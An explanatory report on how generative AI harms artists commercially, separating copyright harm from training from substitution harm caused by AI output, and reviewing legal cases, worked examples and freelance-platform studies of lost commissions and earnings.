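# Commercial harm to artists from AI-generated work, and how it differs from copyright harm

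## Two different harms: copying for training and competition from AI output

Generative AI systems produce pictures, text or music from a short written instruction, called a prompt. Developers build these systems from very large collections of existing human work and sell access to them, often for a few dollars a month. Illustrators, designers, photographers, writers and musicians complain that developers copied their work without asking or paying, and that customers now use AI output where they would once have hired or bought from a person. Both complaints are about money and the same people often make both, but the losses come from different acts by different parties, and either can occur without the other.

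### How developers build and sell a generator

A generator is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the output improves.

Many image generators are diffusion models. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) describes how they work. The developer collects pictures with captions and stores copies of them. A program adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network estimates which part of the result is noise, using the caption as a guide. The program compares that estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network's weights so that the next estimate will be slightly closer. After training on enough pictures, the network can start from pure noise and a new caption, and remove noise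 until a new picture remains. Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, told the Office that it had used about two billion pairs of images and captions.

Text generators work by predicting the next word, or piece of a word. One of the Office's examples is a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The program changes the weights so that "people" becomes more likely after "There are few", and does the same for each word that follows. To write something new, the finished system picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

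The copying therefore happens while the developer gathers the works and trains on them. Whether the finished model also counts as a copy is a separate question, which the English High Court considered when the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI. The judge accepted that the developers had stored Getty's pictures on local and cloud computers, but held that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). Getty has since taken the case to the Court of Appeal (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*), so that finding may not stand.

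Once a model has been trained, its output can compete with artists' work for buyers. In October 2022 the US company Anlatan added an image generator for anime and manga art to its NovelAI service. The generator ran on Stable Diffusion, and access cost as little as $10 a month. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) describes the market it entered, in which artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing such art, attract an audience with free pictures and then earn money from monthly subscriptions and paid requests for particular drawings. A fan who wanted a picture of a favourite character could now pay an artist for it or generate one with NovelAI.

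### The two harms

*Training harm* is the loss caused by copying an artist's work to build a model. It falls on the copyright owner, who is often the artist but may be a publisher or record label that bought the rights. The owner mainly loses a licence fee, along with the chance to refuse. The developer gets free training material. None of this depends on what customers later do with the model.

*Substitution harm* is the loss that occurs when buyers or audiences choose AI output over human work, whatever works the developer used in training. It falls on the artist who would have made the sale or won the commission (a paid order for new work to a client's brief), who may never have had a picture in any training set. The buyer saves money or time, and the AI company gains a customer. Substitution harm can recur with every job, whereas training harm tends to arise once, when the works are copied.

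Models sometimes output near-copies of works from their training data, and the two harms overlap when a customer takes a near-copy instead of buying the original. The artist then loses a sale to a recognisable version of her own picture. Most of the competition that artists complain of comes from output that doesn't closely resemble any single work.

In real systems, the two harms can occur together or separately. NovelAI's generator involves both unlicensed training and competing output. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that artists suing Stability AI allege that it copied their works without authorization, and NovelAI's product is sold in a market where artists take paid commissions. The stock-picture sites Shutterstock and Adobe Stock have permission to train on contributors' pictures, but their generators still compete with those contributors, because customers can prompt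 a generator instead of buying a picture. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shutterstock pays contributors through a fund. Cornell researchers trained another licensed system, the image model CommonCanvas, on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on set terms.

Copying without competition is harder to find among generators, since people build them for their output. The closest well-known case is Google Books. Google scanned whole books without the copyright owners' permission to make a searchable index with short snippets. In 2015 a US appeals court concluded that the snippets did not give readers "effectively competing substitutes" for the books. Google copied the books for search rather than to train a generator, but the economic position is the same. A model used only inside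 a research laboratory would be a purer example. The Authors Guild's *US Copyright Office AI Report Part 3 What Authors Should Know* similarly distinguishes models that produce expressive works like those they trained on from models confined to research or to closed systems.

| Case | Example | Training harm | Substitution harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed training, competing output | NovelAI's image generator, built on Stable Diffusion | Yes | Yes, where buyers switch |
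| Licensed training, competing output | Shutterstock's and Adobe Stock's generators; CommonCanvas | No, if the licence is genuine and the terms fair | Yes, where buyers switch |
| Unlicensed training, no competing output | Google Books (copying for search, the nearest real case) | Yes, if a fee was due | No |
| Licensed training, no competing output | A museum's model for labelling its own photographs of old paintings (hypothetical) | No | No |

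### A £600 book cover

Suppose a small publisher pays an illustrator £600 for each novel cover. For the next book, an editor spends an afternoon making the cover with an image generator instead. The illustrator loses £600, less whatever she can earn in the time the job would have taken. The publisher saves that fee, less the cost of a subscription and the editor's time. This is substitution harm, and so far we have identified it without knowing anything about the training data.

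If the developer also copied forty pictures from her website, and would have paid £1 for each had it needed her permission, she has suffered another £40 of training harm. The £1 price is invented, and serves only to show who keeps the money. Her total loss is £640, of which the developer kept £40 and the publisher kept most of the remaining £600.

If the developer starts again with only licensed or public-domain pictures, the £40 loss disappears, or becomes £40 of income if the illustrator agreed to a licence. But the publisher still generates the cover, so she still loses the commission. Slater (2025), in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers*, argues more generally that a profit-maximising company will use a good model whether or not its training data was licensed, and that the illustrator may be out of a job either way. Slater used to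 work on public policy at Google, which has an obvious interest in the licensing question. The argument still holds if the licensed model is good and cheap enough for the publisher to use, though whether it is good enough is an empirical question.

In the opposite case, the developer copies the forty pictures but no client switches, so she still gets every £600 commission. She has lost the £40 and any say over the copying, and she may have a legal claim. An art-school graduate who has never put a picture online suffers no harm from training, so no payment for training data would reach him. But he still loses £600 if the publisher would have hired him for the cover.

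An artist could fairly object that the two harms are not so separate, because a generator could not make covers without being trained on somebody's pictures. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) describes the Copyright Office's version of this argument, which is that the competing outputs need not copy anyone's work, but earlier copying made them possible. This causal link is real for artists as a group but much weaker for any one of them. If one artist's forty pictures had been left out of a training set of two billion, a publisher would almost certainly have got much the same cover. The exception is when a customer asks for an imitation of a particular artist, whose pictures may then matter a great deal.

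In theory, paying creators for training data can even make substitution worse. Luo and Manzoor's paper models a platform that sells creators' pictures alongside the output of an AI trained on them. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep each creator's sales high enough that she doesn't leave and take her training data with her. Once it pays for the data, it no longer has that reason to protect her sales. It then raises the price of human-made pictures, and the lower-quality creator sells nothing but stays on as a supplier of data. Both creators are better off than they were without payment, but AI displaces more of their sales, even though it is no better and no cheaper. The model covers platforms that need a continuing supply of data from their own contributors, so it does not carry over directly to the publisher and the illustrator.

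### What copyright covers

Copyright gives an owner exclusive rights over a work, chiefly the rights to reproduce it, distribute it and make new works derived from it. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) states that "Copyright protects expression, not ideas, facts, or styles." Expression here means the particular painting or sentences. If our illustrator once painted a fox in a red coat, she can stop a stranger from printing that painting, but not from painting a different animal in the same flat colours and heavy outlines. She also does not own woodland fantasy as a genre, or the publisher's next order.

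In March 2025 OpenAI released an image feature that could redraw users' photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. Kim and colleagues report that Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, called the results "unauthorized". But under the style rule, nobody needs authorization to draw in the Ghibli style. Copying the studio's films to train a model, or publishing a picture that closely matches one of its frames, raises a separate copyright question. The U.S. Copyright Office also notes that an imitation of "style" can sometimes include protected elements of a work.

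Competition without copying is lawful. If an illustrator loses a commission to another who has learned to paint in the same manner and charges £300, she has no copyright claim. In Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, says that "copyright is not meant to insulate creators from competition". Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, go further, arguing that the purpose of intellectual property law is to encourage new ideas, not to support artists' incomes.

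AI complicates this because the developer did copy works during training. In the United States, whether that copying is legal depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Fair use takes account of market effects, which on one contested theory include the dilution of a market by works that copy nothing. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that American courts had not settled the question by 5 November 2026.

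An artist whose only loss is the £600 therefore has little to gain from copyright and may do better with a contract. Some book contracts already include no-AI clauses. When readers suspected AI-generated elements in the cover of a fantasy novel published by Tor, Andrews (2026), in *Generative AI on This Crown’s Cover*, pointed to one such clause in the author's contract and another in Tor's contracts with its artists.

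### Why public debate merges the two

One reason people conflate the two harms is that an artist can sue over copying but not over a client buying something cheaper. Anyone worried about lost work therefore has a reason to frame the complaint as one about copying, and Slater observes that job protection has become a core argument in the copyright dispute. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, finds that people also confuse what is unethical with what is illegal in public debate, and it lists the displacement of creative labour among the problems that copyright is poorly suited to solve.

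Campaigners also run the two harms together. The Statement on AI Training, which giovanh (2025) quotes and disputes in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, calls unlicensed training a "major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of creators. Livelihoods depend mostly on sales and commissions, so the statement treats copying for training as the act and competition from AI output as the injury. In Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, Rachel Hill, who heads the UK's Association of Illustrators, likewise listed "work taken without permission, jobs lost" together with competition from systems built on creators' own work. This isn't dishonest, because many illustrators have experienced all of these harms at once, from the same products.

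Researchers also conflate the two harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a classification of AI harms drawn from social media comments, groups style mimicry, lost licensing revenue and professional displacement under one heading, but limits that heading to copyright violations. Read strictly, the definition excludes a commission lost to a model trained only on licensed work.

Treating the two harms as one causes problems when someone proposes a remedy. *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024), from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, is unusually clear that creators face losses "on two fronts", unpaid use of their works and replacement by AI output. Its headline forecast, that 24% of music creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028, concerns replacement. Yet CISAC's officers mostly ask for rights to authorise and be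 paid for the use of works, and for transparency from AI companies. Those measures could bring in licence fees, but they would reduce the share of revenue at risk only if they also made AI music scarcer, more expensive or worse.

Artists can treat the two questions separately. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), a survey by a company that sells AI tools, describes a middle group that made up 41% of the creatives surveyed. In that group, 92% said developers should not train AI on artists' work without consent, and 77% saw opportunities in AI.

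## How cheap substitutes change artists' earnings, and how the change is measured

An artist's revenue is the number of works she sells multiplied by the price of each. An illustrator who completes five covers a month at £600 each earns £3,000. Cheap AI pictures can reduce either number. If publishers order four covers instead of five, she loses £600. If they order five but pay £480 each, she loses the same amount and works just as long as before.

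Prices can fall even if the client never uses a generator. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, including a marketer whose clients justified lower offers by telling her "I can do this with AI, too." The interviews show how this pressure works but not how common it is. Only three of the 30 described price pressure directly. One of them said his community's unwritten $5 minimum for a logo had collapsed, but he blamed inexperienced underbidders first, and template sites and AI second.

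Some artists have no control over price. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a stock-image site that charges the same price for every picture and pays the artist 33% of the net price, so any harm to artists there has to appear as fewer sales.

An artist can also produce more by using AI herself. If AI halves the time the illustrator needs for a cover, she could make ten a month and earn £6,000, provided publishers want ten and still pay £600 each. But her competitors can buy the same software. If the price drops to £300, she makes twice as many covers for the original £3,000. Hasan calls a similar pattern the "adoption bind", in which each freelancer adopts AI to keep up while the same tools lower prices. This remains a hypothesis, since none of the freelancers said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

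### When lower prices bring in more money

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose illustrators cut their prices by 10%. If the elasticity is 2, orders rise by about 20% and revenue rises by about 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If it is 0.5, orders rise by only about 5% and revenue falls by about 5.5%. A publisher with twelve novels to release needs about twelve covers whatever they cost, so demand for covers is probably inelastic. Demand for portraits of people's video-game characters may be much more elastic, because many players would like one but wouldn't pay $100 for it.

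Elastic demand helps artists only if people still do some of the extra work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives both conditions: demand has to grow as prices fall, and human skill has to remain a necessary complement to the automated tasks. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a general labour market (not one for art) where firms can hire AI workers as well as people. AI does about a third of the work whatever the elasticity of demand, but unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5 and by only 0.7 points when it is 4. Even at 1.5, lower prices increase total spending, so a growing market doesn't by itself protect the people working in it.

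AI works can therefore have two effects at once. *Crowd-out* is a fall in the sales or output of artists who do not use AI, caused by AI works entering the same market. *Market expansion* is growth in total purchases because works became cheaper or more varied. The essay *Dream machine* (2026) argues that expansion accounts for most AI pictures, because their makers would otherwise have had no picture. That may be true of most pictures, but artists can still lose a lot of money.

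### An invented market

Suppose human artists fill 1,000 orders a year for character portraits at $100 each. Sellers then begin offering AI-generated portraits at $54.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders | 1,000 at $100 | 800 at $90 | −20% in number |
| Human artists' revenue | $100,000 | $72,000 | −28% |
| AI orders | None | 1,000 at $54 | New |
| AI sellers' revenue | $0 | $54,000 | New |
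| Total orders | 1,000 | 1,800 | +80% |
| Total spending | $100,000 | $126,000 | +26% |

The market grew by 26% even though the artists lost 28% of their revenue. Of the $28,000 they lost, $20,000 came from the 200 lost orders and $8,000 from the $10 discount on the orders they kept. If each lost order became one AI order, only 200 of the 1,000 AI portraits replaced a commission.

The result also depends on who sells the AI portraits. If the original artists sold half of them, they would together earn another $27,000, and their combined earnings would be down only 1%, although those who avoided AI would still be worse off. On Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of established creators adopted AI as their main tool.

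Total sales in a market can rise while sales of non-AI work fall. The Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), which summarizes newer estimates from Goldberg's stock-image research, reports an 82% rise in total sales alongside a 28% fall in sales of non-AI images. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) finds that books containing AI text sell relatively little on average but are numerous enough to affect the earnings of other books.

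### Difference-in-differences

Artists' sales change for many reasons, so a fall after a generator's release doesn't prove that the generator caused it. Most studies in this field use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group exposed to AI with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. Suppose exposed artists' sales fall by 12%, from 1,000 works to 880, while the comparison group's sales fall by 2%. The researcher assumes that without AI the exposed artists' sales would also have fallen by 2%, to 980, and attributes the remaining 10 percentage points, or 100 sales, to AI.

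This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the trends were parallel before AI arrived. They also need a comparison group that AI barely affected. Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists, because image generators struggled to keep a character consistent from panel to panel. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) compared anime character portraits with wallpapers on a Chinese commission platform. Goldberg and Lam could separate their groups more clearly, because the platform they studied banned AI images of real brands but allowed other AI images.

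Displaced artists can bias the estimate by moving into the comparison group. Suppose neither group's sales would have changed without AI, and comic artists lost 2% only because displaced illustrators began competing with them. AI then reduced illustrators' sales by 12%, not 10%, and also caused the comic artists' 2% loss, which the researcher wrongly assumed would have happened without AI. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, prove more generally that when effects spill over, the estimate equals the effect on the exposed group minus the effect on the comparison group, and cannot be used to separate the two. An estimate of zero could mean that AI harmed nobody or that it harmed both groups equally.

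The gap between categories can also exaggerate what artists lost. If the researcher adds up all the work sold in each category, an illustrator who switches to comics lowers one total and raises the other. Such moves are plausible, because *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises studies in which freelancers changed the jobs they bid for and some left the platform. On Pixiv, 21% of the comic artists already made more than 40% of their posts in the illustration category. Goldberg and Lam tested for spillovers by giving more weight to comparison markets whose pictures least resembled those in the exposed markets, and got largely the same results.

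A wider downturn doesn't bias the estimate if it hits both groups equally, because the subtraction removes it. But suppose shrinking advertising budgets would have cut the exposed artists' sales by 7% and the comparison group's by 2%. The budget cuts then explain 5 of the 10 points, and AI is responsible for only the other 5. Smaller events can also affect the two groups differently. Bookmarks for comics and illustrations on Pixiv diverged shortly before NovelAI's launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022.

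Artists who give up may also be missing from the data. For example, a platform might have five artists who each earn $1,000 a month and five who each earn $200. If AI drives out the second five and reduces the others to $900 each, average earnings on the platform rise from $600 to $900, even though the original ten artists' combined earnings fall from $6,000 to $4,500. A researcher who follows only the artists who stay would find a 10% loss, while the loss across all ten is 25%.

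Kim and colleagues' data have this weakness because they include a creator only until the month of her last post. An illustrator who quits for good drops out instead of counting as zero. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) offers a statistical test for whether a group's make-up has changed. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2022) uses outcomes from before the event to correct for people who leave. Researchers can't use either method to find out what a particular illustrator went on to earn elsewhere.

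*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found that clients are also leaving freelance platforms. Among companies using Ramp, an expense-management firm, more than half of those that bought from online freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there in the same quarter of 2025. The figure covers all kinds of freelance work, and Stevens notes that the wider economy could have contributed. A company that left may have switched to AI, cut its budget, or started hiring its favourite illustrator directly. Platform data show a lost order in every case, even if the illustrator still earns the same amount from that client. The comparison group corrects for direct hiring only if its clients move off the platform to hire directly at the same rate.

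### From uploads to income

Studies of artists rarely include income data, so researchers measure other outcomes, some much more closely tied to lost income than others. The table lists these outcomes from the least closely tied to the most.

| Outcome | What it records | Why it may differ from lost income |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Works that artists post | Most free posts earn nothing directly, and artists may post less for fear of copying |
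| Attention | Views or bookmarks | Only some viewers go on to pay |
| Job posts | Work that clients ask for | Some posts never lead to a paid job |
| Contracts | Jobs that clients award | Pay per job may have changed |
| Prices | Pay per job | The number of jobs may have changed |
| Income | Money that artists receive | Costs, hours and earnings from other sources may have changed |

On Pixiv, a 30% fall in bookmarks could mean a much smaller fall in income if an artist's most loyal subscribers keep paying. Job posts are more closely tied to income, but in Zhang and colleagues' data, an average category had about 124 orders a week, and artists completed about 43 of them. The researchers also valued each order at the bottom of the client's stated budget range rather than the final payment.

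Measuring the change in artists' earnings requires both the number of jobs they get and the prices they charge. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that in Hui, Reshef and Zhou's study of freelance writers, the number of jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5%, so a count of jobs alone would have missed most of the loss. Average prices across the market can overstate the loss. In the invented market, the average price of a portrait falls from $100 to $70, but human artists cut their prices only to $90. The rest of the drop comes from cheap AI orders.

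Multiplying price by quantity is also a quick check on published figures. Zhang and colleagues report that prices fell 64%, orders rose 121% and revenue rose 56%. These are changes in logarithms, equivalent to percentage changes of about −47%, +235% and +76%. If the reported price and order figures were ordinary percentages, revenue would have fallen by about 20%, because 0.36 × 2.21 is about 0.8.

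### What counts as harm, and to whom

An artist suffers measurable commercial harm from substitution if she earns less from her work, after costs and over a given period, than she would have without AI. The best evidence would be total income for artists exposed to AI competition and for a comparison group, including artists who quit or moved to other platforms. Sales data can be enough when they cover all of an artist's clients, because revenue must fall if paid orders fall and prices do not rise. A drop in uploads or bookmarks alone may signal harm, but it does not measure lost income.

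Harm to artists is also different from a loss to society. In the invented market, the $8,000 that artists gave up in discounts stayed with their customers. The 200 buyers who switched saved $46 each, or $9,200 in total, assuming the AI portrait suited them as well. The 800 new buyers gained whatever the portrait was worth to them above $54. If it was worth more than about $68 on average to the new buyers, buyers as a whole gained more than the $28,000 that artists lost, though the artists received none of that gain.

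Buyers' actual gains have to be estimated separately. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, calculate that AI books only modestly raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay. Goldberg and Lam find that buyers of stock images got better and more varied pictures, while artists' revenue may have fallen even as the market expanded. They don't do a full welfare analysis. They also warn that as artists who don't use AI leave the market, the supply of original work could shrink in the long run, which would hurt buyers too.

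## Commissions and freelance jobs

Freelance platforms record who hired whom and often for how much, which makes their data the most direct evidence on lost commissions. The first studies cover the months after the image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. These studies are early evidence that AI can take paid work from artists, but they are a poor guide to how much it takes now because today's tools are far more capable.

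### Designers' jobs and earnings on Upwork

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for short remote jobs. It uses difference-in-differences to compare freelancers who offered design, image editing and art with those in occupations that image generators barely affected. After DALL-E 2's release in April 2022, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. Writers and editors had almost identical losses after ChatGPT's release that November. The average freelancer in the image sample earned about $230 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss is about $12.

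Those percentages are less exact than they look. The share of designers who started at least one job in a given month fell by 1.4 percentage points. About 24% of the whole sample started a job in an average month, so this is a drop of roughly 6%. For the number of jobs to fall by only 2%, the designers who still found work would have had to take on more jobs each, and they didn't.

The mismatch comes from how the researchers handled months without work. They transformed jobs and earnings with the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also accepts zero. Because most of the job counts are zeros and ones, a fall of 0.021 on that scale probably means a fall in jobs nearer 5% than 2.1%. The earnings figure also depends on the currency unit. With earnings in cents instead of dollars, the same data would give a loss of about 12%. Hui and colleagues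 got broadly similar results from several other statistical models, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

The data also leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts by April 2023, and any work designers found elsewhere. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* covers only the first six to eight months after each release, and reports that losses were still growing at the end of that period.

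### Losses among top freelancers

A strong record did not protect designers. In Hui and colleagues' estimates, a freelancer with about 2.7 times another's past earnings lost an extra 3.3 percentage points of income. (The article's text links this extra loss to past earnings only 1% higher, but its regression uses a near-logarithmic scale, on which one unit is about a 2.7-fold difference.) Losses were also larger for designers with higher success rates and for those whose clients had asked for more experienced people. Hourly rates, the number of past jobs and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge made no clear difference. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive" in the article but present it more firmly in their summary for Brookings.

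One possible reason is that weaker designers used AI to close the gap in quality. Another is that the best designers charged more and did not cut their prices much when a cheap substitute arrived. A third is that busier freelancers had more jobs to lose, so they would show larger falls on this scale even if everyone lost the same fraction of their jobs.

Newer data show a similar pattern for writers and translators. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, credentials and reviews became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a slightly better one. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* reports that demand in exposed fields fell by 7%, and that by early 2026 the hiring advantage of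 freelancers with stronger profiles had shrunk by 10.3%.

These results provide almost no evidence about illustrators. The exposure score measures how much of a job a language model could do, and logo design and graphic design score zero. Designers are therefore part of the comparison group, and if image generators reduced their work too, the 7% figure is an underestimate of the losses of writers and translators.

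### Job posts for graphic design and 3D modelling

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, studied job posts on a large, unnamed freelance platform. Their main sample contained 1.2 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. After image generators came out, posts for image work fell by 17% relative to posts for data entry, audio services and video services, which the paper classes as manual-intensive. Their 2024 preprint gives separate figures of 18.5% for graphic design and 15.6% for 3D modelling.

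The 17% estimate may depend on how much weight each country gets. The researchers counted posts by week and country on a logarithmic scale, so a 20% fall in a small country can affect the estimate as much as a 20% fall in a large one. The preprint's totals for the whole platform suggest a smaller effect. After image generators arrived, graphic design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6% to 30.2% of posts, as the shares for writing and software fell. The three manual-intensive categories rose from 12.2% to 13.5%, nearly the same proportional increase. Raw shares don't account for trends that were already under way, so they do not disprove the 17% estimate, but they suggest that image posts held up better in the countries with the most clients.

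The choice of video services as the comparison group could also exaggerate the harm to image work. Their share of posts grew by more than a quarter, and demand for video may have been rising for unrelated reasons. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, notes that Jing Liu and colleagues estimated less disruption to image work in 2023.

A 17% fall in posts and a 5% fall in earnings are not two measurements of the same loss. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, clients hired someone for as few as 25% of posts. Suppose 100 designers share 250 jobs from 1,000 posts, at $100 a job, so each earns $250 on average. Posts then fall by 17%, to 830. Three outcomes are possible:

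- If the missing clients would never have hired anyone, designers still get 250 jobs and lose nothing.
- If clients still hire for a quarter of posts, about 208 jobs remain and total earnings fall by 17%.
- If ten designers also close their accounts, the other 90 earn about $231 each. A researcher who can see only open accounts finds a loss of 8%.

Pay per job can change as well. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining posts for writing and coding jobs were more complex and offered higher pay.

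### A leaked model and a Chinese commission site

On 6 October 2022, hackers leaked the anime image model that NovelAI had launched three days earlier. People in China, who previously had little access to image generators, could now download one for free. Zhang and colleagues used the leak to study Mihuashi, a site where clients post an art order with a budget range and choose among the artists who offer to take it. They compared full-body drawings of anime characters with wallpapers, which they thought the leaked model was unlikely to do well.

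Their headline estimates for character drawings, converted from logarithms to percentages, are a 47% fall in the average price, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue. Those figures cover all posted orders, including many that no artist completed. For completed orders, the converted estimates are a 39% fall in price, a 223% rise in orders and a 97% rise in revenue. The combined earnings of artists who drew characters therefore almost doubled relative to those of artists who made wallpapers.

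About two-thirds of the extra revenue came from personal orders, such as a drawing of someone's own character. The researchers describe commercial orders as relatively stable, but their estimates imply that the number of these orders also rose by 48% and the revenue from them by 34%, while their average price fell by only 9%. Part of the steep fall in the overall price may therefore reflect an influx of small personal orders rather than discounts on the work artists were already selling.

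Artists who had registered before the leak received 98% of the revenue from completed orders. Newcomers with AI had not taken over the market, although they had had less than five months to do so. Zhang and colleagues could not see which artists used AI, so the established artists may have used the leaked model themselves. Of the 11 Bangladeshi design and media freelancers Hasan interviewed, 10 used AI tools. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how evenly the new revenue was spread among artists, so some may have gained a lot while others lost commissions.

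The result also depends on a single comparison between two kinds of picture. The reported standard errors, around 0.000000000000001, are an artefact of having only two categories and don't measure how certain the estimate is. If anime characters became more popular that winter for some other reason, the estimated effect of AI would include the resulting growth.

Even so, the contrast with Upwork is plausible, because demand for character drawings is probably much more elastic than demand for company logos.

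### Upwork in 2025 and 2026

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent platform figures. The researchers work at OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI creates freelance work. They compared each category's share of Upwork job posts in the first half of 2025 with its share a year later, and sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into the same categories.

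| Category | Share of Upwork posts, early 2025 | Share of Upwork posts, early 2026 | Relative change | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% | 5.9% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% | 2.3% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% | 1.0% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% | 14.5% |

Illustration and graphic design each lost 0.14 percentage points. That is a very small change for graphic design, but about a ninth of illustration's already small share. Illustration is also much more common in ChatGPT conversations than in Upwork posts, while graphic design is much more common in Upwork posts. Perhaps people now make simple pictures themselves and still hire someone for a finished layout, although most of those ChatGPT users might never have paid an illustrator.

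Illustration's smaller share of Upwork posts doesn't show that the number of illustration jobs fell. If total posts grew by more than about 13% over the year, clients posted more illustration jobs. The figures also have no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from that of changes in fashion or advertising budgets. Chin and colleagues looked at a longer period and found that 43 of 63 categories fitted a simple substitution pattern, in which work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and other work gained it.

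No study in this group estimates how image generators affected illustrators' pay in 2025 or 2026. The best causal estimates for visual artists are more than three years old.

### Testing AI on real freelance projects

Researchers can also measure whether AI can do the work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. An agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out a task in many steps. Its score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its result to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

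At the launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

A score of 41.3% measures what an agent can do with a fixed set of projects, not the share of jobs freelancers have lost. A freelancer loses a commission only when a client decides to use an agent instead. Many clients have not tried agents or want a particular artist, and some who do try will find the result unusable and hire a person after all. Freelancers can also use agents to complete their own commissions, and lower costs may bring in new orders.

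Artists can lose work to AI even when it scores low on the index. Upwork designers were already losing work in 2022, three years before the best agent scored 2.5%. The index requires a complete project of professional quality, but a client may accept a worse picture that costs almost nothing.

The score does help show when trying AI first becomes worthwhile. Suppose an editor who pays £600 for a book cover can try an agent for £50, including the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. If the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, each attempt saves an average of £15 in fees, less than the £50 it costs. At 41.3%, it saves about £248. The break-even success rate is about 8%, so an editor could reasonably try AI first on every cover even if it fails on most of them. The £50 is invented, and covers may be easier or harder than the average project in the index.

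### New work, and what it pays

AI also creates paid jobs. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for "generative AI and creative production" grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total earnings from these contracts rose by about 65%. Earnings per freelancer rose only if the number of freelancers sharing the work grew by less than that. *Upwork's In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that demand for AI video generation and editing grew by 329%, but the passage gives no starting number to show how large that market is.

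Freelance jobs that involve AI tend to have larger budgets because they involve more work. Chin and colleagues count a post as AI-related if the client wants AI skills, requires AI tools or needs someone to improve AI output. Within the same category and month, these posts offered fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts, but hourly rates only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts also worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than those on other hourly contracts.

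Some of the new work is repairing or redrawing AI pictures. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* (2026) describes clients who generate an image, like it, and then pay a person to remake it. One company, Art & See, offers this as a service. TechRadar's examples show that demand exists, but not how many artists benefit or whether they earn as much as they did from original commissions.

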